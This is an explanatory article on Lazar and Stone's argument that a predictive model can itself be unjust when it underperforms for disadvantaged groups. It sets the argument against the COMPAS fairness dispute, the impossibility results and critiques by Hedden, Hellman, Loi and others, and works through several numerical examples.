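# "On the Site of Predictive Justice" by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone: whether a predictive model can itself be unjust

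## The dispute over fair predictions before the paper, 2016 to 2022

*On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) is a philosophy paper by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone of the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at the Australian National University. It is about predictive models, software that courts, banks and hospitals use to estimate from past cases how likely someone is to, for example, reoffend or default on a loan. Lazar and Stone argue that if a model performs worse for a systematically disadvantaged group, that can be grounds for moral criticism of the model itself, independently of the effects of using it.

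The controversial part is "independently". In this debate, a prediction is an inference from past cases to the probability that a new case has some feature. That feature can be in the present, as when a program estimates whether a patient already has a disease. A decision is what someone does with the prediction, such as refusing bail. Decisions can clearly be unjust. A dispute over one American risk score led researchers to ask whether a prediction can be unjust too, before anyone acts on it.

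### COMPAS

In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) examined COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts in many parts of the United States consulted such scores when setting bail, and in some states when passing sentence. The maker, Northpointe, based its scores on 137 questions, such as whether a parent had been in prison or how many friends took drugs. None was about race. For Broward County in Florida, the reporters obtained the scores of over 7,000 people whom police had arrested during 2013 or 2014, and looked up which of them faced new criminal charges within two years.

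They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. On that reading, COMPAS was wrong about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but in different ways. Long (2020) reports in *Fairness in machine learning* that 805 of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest had a high-risk score (44.9%), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest (23.5%). These percentages are false positive rates, the share of people without the predicted feature whom the model wrongly predicts to have it. The false negative rate, the share of people with the feature whom the model misses, was higher for white defendants (47.7%) than for black defendants (28.0%).

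Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had mishandled a cutoff date in their dataset, which raised the apparent two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. But the error made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not overturn the central finding.

Northpointe replied that the reporters had picked the wrong measure. Among defendants labelled high-risk, about the same proportion of each race went on to reoffend, so the label was equally good evidence for both races. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, similarly defended COMPAS on the ground that its scores were calibrated. Full calibration within groups requires that, in each group, the share of people with a given risk score who have the predicted feature equals that score. For example, 30% of the women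 who score 0.3 must have the feature, and so must 30% of the men who score 0.3. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so the dispute concerned a weaker property, that defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both races. COMPAS scores approximately had this property.

### Why the two measures conflict

Both sides' figures were correct. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such a conflict is almost unavoidable. They combined calibration within groups with two conditions that generalise equal error rates. People who have the predicted feature should receive the same average score whichever group they belong to, and the same should hold among people who lack it. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same base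 rate, which is the share of a group that has the feature. It can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of those cases. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human judges as well as to an algorithm.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a parallel result for yes-or-no predictions and set out the arithmetic behind it. Write *p* for the base rate, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of positive predictions that turn out correct. Then:

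FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value, as Northpointe said of COMPAS, but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match unless the predictions are perfect. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates, if the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Some critics had objected that the reporters set the bar for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at the stricter cutoff of 7.

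In an invented example, two thousand people sit in two rooms, each holding a coin. Some of the coins land heads with probability 0.6 and the rest with probability 0.1. The predictor has access to each coin's probability, gives it to the holder as a score, and predicts heads when the score is above 0.5.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 0.6 coin | 800 | 200 |
| People with a 0.1 coin | 200 | 800 |
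| Expected heads (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Expected false positive rate | 320 of 500 tails (64%) | 80 of 800 tails (10%) |
| Expected false negative rate | 20 of 500 heads (4%) | 80 of 200 heads (40%) |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms, because a 0.6 coin has a 60% chance of landing heads in either one. But among people whose coins land tails, those in room A are more than six times as likely as those in room B to have had a wrong prediction of heads. Room A has more 0.6 coins, so it has more predictions of heads and more wrong ones. It also has fewer tails, which further raises the rate of wrong predictions among them.

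To equalize the false positive rates by lowering room A's to 10%, the predictor would have to predict heads for only 125 of the 800 people in room A with 0.6 coins, and tails for the other 675, while still predicting heads for everyone in room B with the same coin. Room A's false negative rate would then rise from 4% to 85%. Long makes the general point that when a score is calibrated and base rates are unequal, equal false positive rates require different thresholds for different groups. He concludes that equal false positive rates do not track fairness at all, but adds that this does not make the use of COMPAS fair.

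### Hedden's rooms

Many people take the impossibility result to mean that every imperfect model must be unfair to someone. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, concluded instead that most of the competing measures are not requirements of fairness. He describes a perfectly fair algorithm and checks which measures it violates. Any measure it violates is not necessary for fairness.

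His predictor is the one in the example above, which takes the number on the coin's label as its score and predicts heads if the score exceeds 0.5. People get their coins and rooms at random. The predictor does not use the room, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well. The false positive and false negative rates still differ between the rooms, though it is hard to see what complaint anyone could have about being in one room rather than the other.

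Hedden's own example is a stronger counterexample than the one in the table, because its rooms have equal base rates. In room A, twelve people hold coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and eight hold coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, ten people hold coins with a 0.6 chance and ten hold coins with a 0.4 chance. Half the coins in each room should land heads. Yet the false positive rates are 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. In the invented example the positive predictive value is 60% in both rooms, so that example counts only against requiring equal error rates. Hedden's also counts against requiring equal positive predictive values, the measure Northpointe favoured. The rates differ because room B's coins are closer calls than room A's, and even the best possible predictor makes more mistakes about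 close calls.

Hedden tests eleven criteria in this way, and all but calibration within groups fail. He also argues briefly for calibration on the grounds that, without it, the same score would be stronger evidence about a member of one group than about a member of another, which looks like treating people differently because of their group. Still, he writes only that no criterion "except perhaps" calibration is necessary for fairness, and he doubts that calibration is sufficient. He allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of some other problem, such as a model relying on a proxy for race.

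Hedden's example uses rooms in place of races, and he acknowledges that the rooms are not socially constructed, have no history of oppression and do not affect how anybody's coin lands. He replies that a single counterexample, however artificial, is enough to refute a claim of necessity. That is logically right, but it refutes only the claim that equal error rates are a condition of fairness everywhere. Someone could accept everything he says about the rooms and still hold that unequal performance becomes objectionable where it results from injustice against a real group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone later took this position.

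Hedden is closer to Lazar and Stone than his conclusion suggests, because he does not rule out moral standards for predictions as such. He considers the objection that predictions cannot be unfair if they lead to no action, and replies that beliefs may be wrong in themselves. If a guest at a club takes a Black man for a member of staff because most Black people there are staff, something seems morally amiss with the belief even if the guest never acts on it. Hedden thinks that at most one statistical standard is a moral requirement on predictions.

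### Where the moral question lies

If a calibrated model still contributes to harm, Hedden advises looking for the fault in how people use the model or in the society around it, rather than in the model itself. Philosophers use the term "site of justice" for the kind of thing to which a demand of justice applies, and by 2022 there were several rival proposals about the site in cases like COMPAS.

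Kuppler and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions*, locate justice in the decision. In their account, an institution with a scarce good to distribute first predicts something it cannot yet observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and then applies a rule to decide who gets the good. They treat fairness as a property of the prediction and justice as a property of the rule. A rule is just if it approximates a well-justified principle of distribution, such as desert or need. For example, a university department that predicts researchers' citation records could use the predictions to interview the strongest candidates, on grounds of desert, or to offer career support to its weakest staff, on grounds of need. Both uses rely on the same type of prediction, and on this account justice depends only on what the department does with it.

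They see little room for moral debate about the prediction itself, which they think should be as accurate as possible for everyone. But they also ask for "error fairness", meaning that a model's errors should not vary systematically with any characteristic of the people it scores, observed or unobserved. They admit that nobody can verify this for unobserved characteristics and that hardly any model could satisfy it perfectly. They want it anyway because, they argue, all candidates have the same claim to equally good predictions. This is surely a moral claim about the prediction, so the division of labour is less clean than the vocabulary makes it look. It also covers everyone equally, whereas Lazar and Stone's principle of predictive justice specifically concerns groups that are already disadvantaged.

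In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) make an argument about procedures that centres on background disadvantage. They start from the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment, and ask which cases are alike. In their example, a US mortgage lender has a model that predicts default accurately and treats everyone with the same credit risk the same way. One applicant is a single mother whose employment record has gaps because she could not find affordable childcare. Two more are a couple in a historically redlined district, where discriminatory lending long shut Black residents out of loans. A fourth is just as risky but has faced no comparable injustice. The model treats all four the same way.

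Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think this fails the maxim, because how each applicant came to be risky matters to whether their cases are alike. Better accuracy would not help, because structural injustice affects both the model's inputs and the risk it estimates, so the predictions can stay accurate for as long as the injustice lasts. Hiding applicants' race would not help either. Formerly redlined neighbourhoods have more pavement and fewer trees, so even local temperature can act as a proxy for race. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach ask the people in charge to be cautious, by finding out how far injustice has shaped a result, and by suspending belief and gathering more information when the evidence is too uncertain. How much better the single mother should fare than the fourth applicant depends on a wider theory of just outcomes, and they decline to choose one. Their argument also may not apply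 to a model that nobody uses, since their complaint is about decision procedures.

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that even this kind of frame is too narrow if it stops at the moment of decision. He imagines a risk score that is never wrong. It would satisfy both calibration and equal error rates, since perfect prediction is one of the two exceptions to the impossibility result. But it would also send a larger share of Black defendants to jail before trial, because past and present discrimination has left Black Americans in conditions that raise the risk of crime. Northpointe had said the gap in false positives was to be expected from an unbiased score when two groups "happen to have" different risk profiles. Green objects that the difference in risk is a result of discrimination. His example is a difficulty for anyone who looks for injustice in unequal performance,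 because the perfect score performs equally well for both groups.

He proposes changing the conditions around the decision, both by reducing the social disparities that make one group score worse and by lowering the stakes, so that a bad score does less damage. For college admissions, he suggests more equal schooling and more routes to a comfortable life without a degree. Equal base rates would remove the mathematical conflict, and the conflict would hardly matter if the scores had little effect on people's lives. These are large reforms, however, and as Hedden had pointed out a year earlier, the companies and local agencies that build or choose predictive models usually have no power to make them. A county court, for example, may have to choose between two risk scores even though it cannot change the schools or the bail laws.

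## The paper's argument, 2023: a model can be unjust apart from its use

Seth Lazar presented *On the Site of Predictive Justice* in 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The philosophy journal *Noûs* printed it in 2024 (volume 58, issue 3). Jake Stone was a PhD student at the time, according to the MINT Lab's *'On the Site of Predictive Justice' published in Nous*. The account below is based on Lazar's conference handout, the published abstract and later works that discuss the paper, not on the full journal text.

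Lazar and Stone argue that models have to meet moral standards as well as standards of accuracy and evidence. They call these moral standards predictive justice and distinguish them from the moral standards for decisions. They place themselves between two camps, which they call minimalists and maximalists, and argue against both. Minimalists want engineers to concentrate on model performance and leave the social costs to policymakers, while maximalists want to build just societies instead of refining abstract criteria for fair algorithms.

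### What the claim is about

When a court uses a risk score, one could call several things unjust, including the single prediction about a defendant, the model that produced it, the judge's decision, and the court system around them. In the abstract, Lazar and Stone write of criticising "these predictions themselves", but the standard they defend is about how well a model performs for whole groups. A hospital's model may miss one woman's heart disease through bad luck, but if it misses heart disease in women twice as often as in men, that pattern is a property of the model.

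Lazar and Stone's thesis is that the norms for models are "explanatorily distinct" from the norms for decisions, meaning that one can explain why a model is unjust without showing that anyone used it to make an unjust decision. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, hold the opposite view, that COMPAS created no discrimination until judges acted on its scores.

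### Beliefs that wrong people

The closest precedent in philosophy is doxastic wrong, the idea that one person can wrong another just by believing something about them. In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) give the example of someone with a long history of alcohol problems who has been sober for eight months. They get through a reception without a drink, but someone spills wine on their sleeve. At home their wife smells the wine and concludes that they have relapsed. Her conclusion is understandable, but it still hurts them. She could apologise for not asking first, or for letting her suspicion show, but either apology would seem empty if she still believed they had relapsed. Basu and Schroeder infer that the wrong lies in the belief. On their definition, a doxastic wrong is done to a particular person, lies in the belief rather than in anything the believer does before or afterwards,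 and depends on what the belief is about that person.

Basu (2018), in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, applies the idea to beliefs that the evidence seems to support. In a society shaped by racism, statistics about race may support the belief that a particular diner will tip badly. Basu argues that this belief can wrong the diner even if it is true. A model that learns accurately from the records of an unjust society is a similar case.

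However, the abstract describes predictive justice only as "related to" doxastic wrong, and there are good reasons for this caution. An error rate is a fact about a group, so it may have no particular victim. The content of the prediction may also not be demeaning. For example, a model that misses skin cancer on dark skin wrongly rates ill people as healthy, which attributes nothing demeaning to them.

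Models usually output probabilities, and philosophers disagree about whether a degree of belief can wrong someone. Fritz and Jackson think it can, if a belief can. They imagine a husband who tells his wife he is "quite confident" she is drinking again, though he doesn't fully believe it, and they find this almost as objectionable as believing it. Quanbeck, in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, replies that forming a belief closes the question, whereas a degree of belief leaves it open, and that only beliefs can in themselves wrong people. If Quanbeck is right, a well-supported risk score of 0.7 does not by itself wrong the defendant, and predictive justice needs some other basis. Lazar and Stone offer one, because their principle depends on injustice in the surrounding society, not on what a prediction expresses about the person.

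### The principle

According to Lazar and Stone, a model is predictively just only if nobody could improve "its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups" without "a disproportionate decline in its performance for systematically advantaged groups".

"Only if" makes this a necessary condition, so a model that doesn't meet it is unjust, but one that does may still be unjust for some other reason.

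The phrase "systematically disadvantaged" ties the principle to background injustice. Lazar and Stone call the principle political rather than welfarist, so a group's claim to priority comes from its place in an unjust society, not from how badly off its members are. They do not settle which groups count or what to do about people who belong to several, and this matters in practice. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) calculate that a modest list of attributes, including nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, yields 2,592 combined groups. Many would be too small for anyone to measure a model's performance on them reliably.

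Taken literally, the principle implies that a model can be unjust even if it is equally accurate for every group. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of people in each group, and its developers could cut that to 4% for a disadvantaged group without making anyone else worse off. Under the principle, that model is unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a narrower version, on which an unjust model must also be less accurate for the disadvantaged group than for the advantaged one. This is probably closer to what Lazar and Stone have in mind, since they usually write about underperformance. But the literal version fits the reading of Himmelreich and colleagues, who find in predictive justice an idea similar to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

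Whether a model "cannot be improved" depends on the available alternatives. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), which concerns European discrimination law, describes how a model that is too simple can fit the majority's data and misfit a minority whose data look different. Developers may be able to fix this by adding a relevant feature, such as a patient's sex, or by including more of the minority's cases in training, and the model may stay just as accurate for everybody else. The principle is clear in such cases. It is less clear when the only remedy is to collect a lot of new data, because it mentions losses of performance for advantaged groups but not money or privacy. A developer who could improve a model only by spending ten times its budget would presumably have some excuse.

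### A worked case

The hardest word to interpret is "disproportionate". Suppose a lender can choose between two models for a population of 1,000 disadvantaged and 9,000 advantaged people.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among 1,000 disadvantaged people | 120 (12%) | 60 (6%) | 60 fewer |
| Errors among 9,000 advantaged people | 270 (3%) | 360 (4%) | 90 more |
| All errors | 390 (3.9%) | 420 (4.2%) | 30 more |

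A minimalist who cares only about overall accuracy would choose model 1. That choice may violate the principle, because model 2 halves the error rate for the disadvantaged group. If "disproportionate" refers to rates, switching to model 2 lowers the disadvantaged group's error rate by six percentage points and raises the advantaged group's by one, which hardly looks disproportionate. But if it refers to numbers of people, the switch adds 90 errors for the advantaged group and removes only 60 for the disadvantaged group, and an advantaged applicant could reasonably ask why that is a good trade.

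Lazar and Stone cannot intend a simple count of people, though. Suppose that every error counts equally, and that a decline is disproportionate whenever it adds at least as many errors as it removes. Then the available model with the fewest errors overall, which is the minimalist's choice, always satisfies the principle, because any change that helps the disadvantaged group must add at least as many errors elsewhere. To rule out that choice, the principle must either compare rates or give extra weight to errors about disadvantaged people. In this example, model 1 fails if each of those errors counts more than one and a half times as much as an error about an advantaged person.

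Comparing rates can favor a model with more total errors when the disadvantaged group is very small. With 100 disadvantaged and 9,900 advantaged people and the same percentages, the switch to model 2 would remove 6 errors and add 99. But weighting by group size can leave small groups unprotected. Himmelreich and colleagues object on this ground to a standard proposed by Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's performance gap by the group's share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model could count as fair even if all its predictions were wrong for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population. The handout doesn't specify how to weigh errors in one group against errors in the other, so two people could accept the principle and disagree about model 1.

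But they could agree that the aim is not equality. Model 2 still has a higher error rate for disadvantaged people (6%) than for advantaged people (4%). A lender could equalise model 1's error rates by giving both groups a 12% error rate, but this would not help the disadvantaged group, and the principle gives no reason to do it.

### Why disadvantaged groups get priority

Lazar and Stone base the priority on a claim about how societies produce knowledge. People who build ways of representing the world, "from sensors to the census", tend to treat the experience of advantaged groups as normal and to optimise for it. What they build then works less well for everyone else, which helps sustain the original injustice. If that is true, they argue, developers have two kinds of reason to counteract this tendency: a backward-looking reason to remedy past injustice, and a forward-looking reason not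 to contribute to or participate in the shared habits of thought that sustain it.

The forward-looking reason seems to conflict with the abstract's aim of criticising models "independently" of their downstream effects, since helping to sustain injustice is an effect. Part of the answer may be that a model can sustain injustice even if no particular decision is based on it. For example, a widely cited health model that works only for men could encourage doctors to think of men's symptoms as standard, whether or not any hospital uses its scores to treat patients. The word "participate" may also be part of the answer, because people often think it wrong to join in something bad even when their joining makes no difference.

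The two reasons are harder to apply to a model that sits unused on a laptop. Improving it would remedy nothing, and it is doubtful that its developer participates in anything by not improving it. The reasons therefore support a standard for models that people endorse and rely on, separate from the standards for particular decisions. They give much less support to the idea that a model with no effects could be unjust.

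### What makes an injustice worse

Lazar and Stone allow that predictive injustice comes in degrees. The degree depends first on how much of the underperformance is avoidable. They accept that an innocent statistical artefact can reduce the injustice. Their example is inframarginality, where error rates differ because the groups' members are spread differently across the range of risk, as in Hedden's rooms.

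A gap in a model's performance between groups is worse when it has an objectionable cause. Lazar and Stone give the example of exam-monitoring software, which works less well for students with darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the default for cameras. They conclude that developers need to find out why a model underperforms, as well as by how much. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) explain in *Evidence Without Injustice* that, on this theory, the same gap also matters more in a society where the disadvantaged group suffers deeper injustice.

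In a case like COMPAS, black and white defendants reoffend at different rates, so any imperfect score with equal positive predictive values must have some gap in error rates between them. If discrimination produced the different reoffending rates, the gap is morally objectionable even though it is mathematically unavoidable. A developer could lower the false positive rate for black defendants by raising their threshold for "high risk", but the model would then miss more of the black defendants who do reoffend. Whether this improves the model's performance for them depends on which errors matter more, which the principle alone does not determine.

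Lazar and Stone also think that, other things being equal, it is worse for a state to endorse an unjust model than for an individual to do so, and worse for a large technology company than for a small contractor, because acquiescence in injustice matters more when it comes from the powerful. Two copies of the same program can therefore differ in how unjust they are, so "the model itself" has to mean a model that someone endorses in a particular society, not just the code.

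### The reply to Hedden

This also explains why Lazar and Stone are not troubled by Hedden's example of coins and rooms, which he used to argue that fairness does not require equal error rates. They agree that his predictor is not unjust, because an innocent statistical artefact fully explains the difference between the rooms, there is no background injustice, and nothing is at stake. They then suggest adding the missing features one at a time. If people play the game repeatedly under the same conditions, with benefits and burdens attached to the predictions, it starts to seem less fair. If one room's occupants also belong to an oppressed group, it seems worse still.

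Lazar and Stone object to Hedden's method. Hedden removes the social setting, finds that unequal error rates are harmless, and takes this to show what such rates contribute to fairness in general. But abstract examples, they argue, sometimes leave out the features that cause an injustice. They also argue that moral considerations do not simply add up, so something harmless in isolation may be objectionable in combination with something else. They accept that some norms of justice may hold in every possible world, but think that context-dependent norms also matter, and arguably matter more.

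This changes the question from what fairness requires everywhere to what it requires in societies like ours, so it does not refute Hedden. Lazar and Stone still disagree with him about where the fault lies. Hedden would look for it in the use of a calibrated model or in the surrounding society, whereas they find some of it in the model. The modified coin game does not settle this, because if wrong predictions of heads start to cost people money, Hedden can say that the rules about who pays have become unfair while the predictor is as fair as before. To answer him, Lazar and Stone need their positive argument about how skewed models sustain injustice.

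The reply also makes stakes more important than the abstract suggests. If Hedden's predictor is not unjust partly because nothing is at stake, then a model's possible effects bear on whether it is unjust. Perhaps stakes matter here as they do for scales. Inaccurate scales wouldn't matter if nobody needed to weigh anything, but a customs officer can condemn them before any trader loses money.

### Keeping predictions apart from decisions

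Lazar and Stone give three reasons not to judge a model simply by the decisions it leads to. One is that doing so would be circular. A bank that refuses someone a loan wants to justify the refusal by pointing to a prediction of default. If the bank chose its model because it liked the resulting pattern of refusals, the prediction no longer independently supports any of them.

They also see a slippery slope towards building models to serve political ends. They worry that engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the people with the democratic authority to decide such things. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, similarly suspects that technical work on fairness appeals to some people as a "back door for values" that seems to avoid political debate.

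This is why Lazar and Stone assign responsibility for predictive justice to the engineers who design and deploy models. Engineers should make sure a model works as well as it reasonably can for disadvantaged groups, and should give the people with proper authority influence over what happens next.

A score between 0 and 1 yields errors in the ordinary sense only once someone picks a threshold for acting on it, so Lazar and Stone propose testing a model across a range of reasonable thresholds. Suppose a lender could reasonably turn people down at any predicted risk of default from 10% to 30%. If the model does worse for a disadvantaged group at every threshold in that range, the criticism holds whichever one the lender picks. The lender is still free to choose any threshold within the range, but has no authority to choose an unreasonable one.

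Choosing a reasonable range of thresholds, however, requires some idea of what decisions the model is for. Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, recalls the philosopher Richard Rudner's argument that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist needs far more evidence that a drug with a lethal ingredient is safe than that a machine is stamping belt buckles properly. A model's use can even change which errors are harmful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a high rate of false positives for black prisoners seems unfair to them if it leads to imprisonment, but not if it leads to beneficial services.

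Engineers could avoid thresholds by checking calibration. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that equal predictive accuracy ensures that a score means the same thing for each group. But a model can be calibrated and still nearly useless for one group. If 20% of a group default and the model gives every member a score of 0.2, it is perfectly calibrated for that group, but its scores don't separate safe borrowers from risky ones. Engineers could also measure how often the model ranks a person who will default above one who won't. This would expose the problem without a threshold, but it would also count ranking mistakes that would never affect a reasonable decision.

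Evaluating a model across a range of thresholds therefore makes the evaluation independent of any one decision, but not of the kind of decision the model is meant to inform. That may be enough for Lazar and Stone, who say only that the proposal "mitigates" the circularity. A bank can consider how bad different mistakes would be before it tests a model, without choosing the model for the refusals it produces.

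Lazar and Stone also concede that just outcomes and procedures matter more than predictive justice. Green's imaginary risk score, which is never wrong but leads courts to jail a larger share of Black defendants, shows how much they concede. The score satisfies their principle, because nobody could improve its performance for anyone. They can still object to jailing people based on the score, but their objection would have to be to the jailing and the conditions behind it, not to the score itself.

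## How others have used and challenged it, 2023 to 2026

At least three later works discuss Lazar and Stone's paper, none for more than a few paragraphs. They are an encyclopedia entry, a paper on policing algorithms and a paper on measuring fairness for small groups. Other writers have defended views that conflict with the paper's central claim, but as part of a wider debate about fair algorithms.

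### The encyclopedia's reading

In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness, listed as new on July 30, 2025, Deborah Hellman treats many theories of algorithmic fairness as interpretations of the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. Some theorists take this to mean that a score must be equally good evidence about each group, or equally accurate. Hedden's defence of calibration and Benjamin Eva's proposal that each group's average risk score should match its base rate are examples. Others take the maxim to require equal care for the people in each group. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King, for example, treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness.

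Hellman places Lazar and Stone among the equal-care theorists, but they fit the group only loosely. Their principle goes beyond equal care by giving disadvantaged groups priority, though one could see this as correcting for unequal care in the past. She also observes that equal-care theorists tend to emphasise the connection between an algorithm and the decisions it supports. Lazar and Stone, however, want to keep the two separate.

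Hellman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts Lazar and Stone's method with that of Hedden and Eva, who think one can tell whether an algorithm is fair in itself without knowing the history of the groups. Eva grants that people mostly care about groups such as races and sexes, but he thinks his measure is just as meaningful for invented groups. Lazar and Stone appeal instead to "situated, contextual facts". Hellman finds a similar concern with real social groups in the work of David Gray Grant, who points out that a poor person who would repay a loan may be unable to show it, because everything the lender can observe, such as their neighbourhood, suggests that they would not. In this way, a model can underperform for a disadvantaged group even if nobody made a technical mistake.

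### Crime records and cameras

Loi and colleagues discuss the paper in more detail and think it leaves something out. They compare two ways a city could direct its police. One program learns from records of past crimes where crime is likely and sends extra patrols there. When someone reports a violent crime, the other program scans footage from cameras spread evenly across the city and sends officers to the scene or nearby. Both programs send police to minority neighbourhoods more often, because violent crime is more common there, so innocent residents of those neighbourhoods face more mistaken stops, searches and shootings. To Loi and colleagues, the program that uses crime records still seems less fair, though they allow that the cameras may be worse for privacy.

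Loi and colleagues argue that existing theories cannot explain why the first program seems worse than the second. Unequal error rates don't explain it, because the first program would still seem worse if the city required stronger evidence from the crime records before sending a patrol, so that both programs had the same false positive rate. Hellman's theory that it is wrong to compound an earlier injustice counts against both programs, since both add the harms of policing to the harms of segregation. Loi and colleagues say Lazar and Stone's principle cannot distinguish the programs either, because both operate in the same unjust society.

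This last step does not follow, because the principle compares a model's performance with what its developers could achieve, and that can differ between two programs in the same city. Suppose each program sends unnecessary patrols to 10% of the crime-free blocks in minority neighbourhoods and 4% of those elsewhere. The first program would violate the principle if the city could cut its 10% to 6% by replacing arrest records with victims' reports, without making anyone else worse off, while the camera program would satisfy the principle if no available change would improve it.

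Lazar and Stone also think the wrong is worse if a model learned from what Lazar's handout for *On the Site of Predictive Justice* calls a "socially unjust past". This applies to a program that learns from crime records, but not necessarily to one that recognises suspects on camera. Loi and colleagues mention the role of past injustice when they describe the theory, but do not apply it to their own example.

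The reply is still incomplete. The camera program's mistakes also fall mostly on minority neighbourhoods, again because segregation and disinvestment led to more crime there. If all that matters is whether injustice caused the disparity, both programs have the same problem. Lazar and Stone would need to explain why it is worse for a program to use the effects of injustice as evidence than to respond to a crime that injustice helped to cause. But this is an omission in their theory, not a counterexample to it, because the principle states only a necessary condition. Two programs can both satisfy it and still differ morally in some other way.

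Loi and colleagues call Lazar and Stone's principle "Predictive Parity", which is confusing because the name usually refers to something else. Scantamburlo and colleagues, for example, use it to mean equality of positive predictive values, the kind of measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Lazar and Stone's principle does not require any quantity to be equal.

To explain the difference between the two programs, Loi and colleagues propose a test of their own. First, find out why a piece of evidence is informative. Then ask whether that explanation involves a structural injustice, meaning social processes that systematically put large groups at a disadvantage. If it does, imagine a similar society without the injustice and ask whether the evidence would still be informative there. Evidence fails the test if it would not. They give examples from policing and medicine:

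| Evidence | What it indicates | Still informative without the injustice? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera footage of a crime | Where the crime is happening | Yes, because cameras would work the same way |
| Past crimes in a segregated, poor district | Where crime will happen | Probably not, because crime would be more evenly spread |
| Past crimes at a busy station | Where crime will happen | Yes, because crowds would still attract thieves |
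| A patient's diabetes | That a certain drug will work less well | Yes, because the reason is biological |
| A patient's unstable housing | That treatment will go badly | No, because patients would be able to attend appointments and store their medicine |

Predicting diabetes passes Loi and colleagues' test even though injustice makes diabetes more common in some communities, because the test concerns the link between the evidence and the outcome, not how people came to have the condition. COMPAS probably fails, because it relies on facts, such as prior arrests and employment, that might not predict reoffending in a just society. No one can be sure, since this depends on judgments about an imaginary society. Loi and colleagues admit that such judgments are uncertain, but they think reasonable confidence is enough. It is easy to be confident that cameras would still work without redlining,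 but much harder to say how well a prior conviction would predict a new one in a just society.

In their view, failing the test is a reason for caution about punitive uses of the evidence, such as extra patrols, and a reason in favour of supportive uses, such as better street lighting. If patients do badly because they can't get to the clinic, the hospital should offer them transport instead of giving the drug to someone else.

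Data that the principle requires can therefore fail the test. Suppose that adding data on housing would make a hospital's model more accurate for poor patients and no less accurate for others. Lazar and Stone's principle would require the hospital to add the data if it could. But the data fail Loi and colleagues' test, so the hospital should be wary of using the predictions to deny treatment. The two are compatible as long as the principle applies to building the model and the test to using it, which gives some support to Lazar and Stone's separation of predictions from decisions.

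### Whether only decisions can be unfair

Several writers reject that separation, or define it so that nothing on the model's side counts as unfair. The handout does not answer these writers by name, so the replies below are inferences from its argument.

Scantamburlo and colleagues think that only a decision system, meaning a model together with a rule for acting on its output, can be fair or unfair. In their view, fairness is about consequences for people's lives, and a prediction has none until someone acts on it. Nobody can work out those consequences from the model alone, because the same prediction can lead to different decisions. A bank with the same estimate of an applicant's risk, for example, may lend at one interest rate and refuse at another. The people who build a model and the people who decide with it also often work in different departments or even companies.

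Scantamburlo and colleagues nevertheless hold that builders must deliver a meaningful and robust prediction and give the decision-maker all the information needed to act fairly. A builder whose model works badly for women, and who could easily have fixed it, has arguably failed in the first duty. Lazar and Stone could say that this failure is what they mean by predictive injustice, and that a decision-maker often cannot repair it. A bank can set a different threshold for women, but this will not help it identify which women will repay if the model's scores do not distinguish them from those who will not.

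At this point, the dispute is partly about the word "unfair". Both sides can agree that the builder did something wrong before the bank made any decision. The remaining question is whether the builder wronged anyone if no bank ever uses the model. Scantamburlo and colleagues' answer is no, which is the more natural one.

Narayanan objects to judging algorithms in isolation for a different reason. He thinks their statistical properties have little to do with what happens to people, and he calls it "effectively a category error" to ask whether an algorithm itself is fair. He would rather study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the whole organisation that sets goals, makes policy and decides individual cases, including the officials who interpret the scores. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, for example, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. This happened because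 judges' leniency increased more in mostly white rural counties than in more racially mixed urban areas, not because the scores were more biased than the judges.

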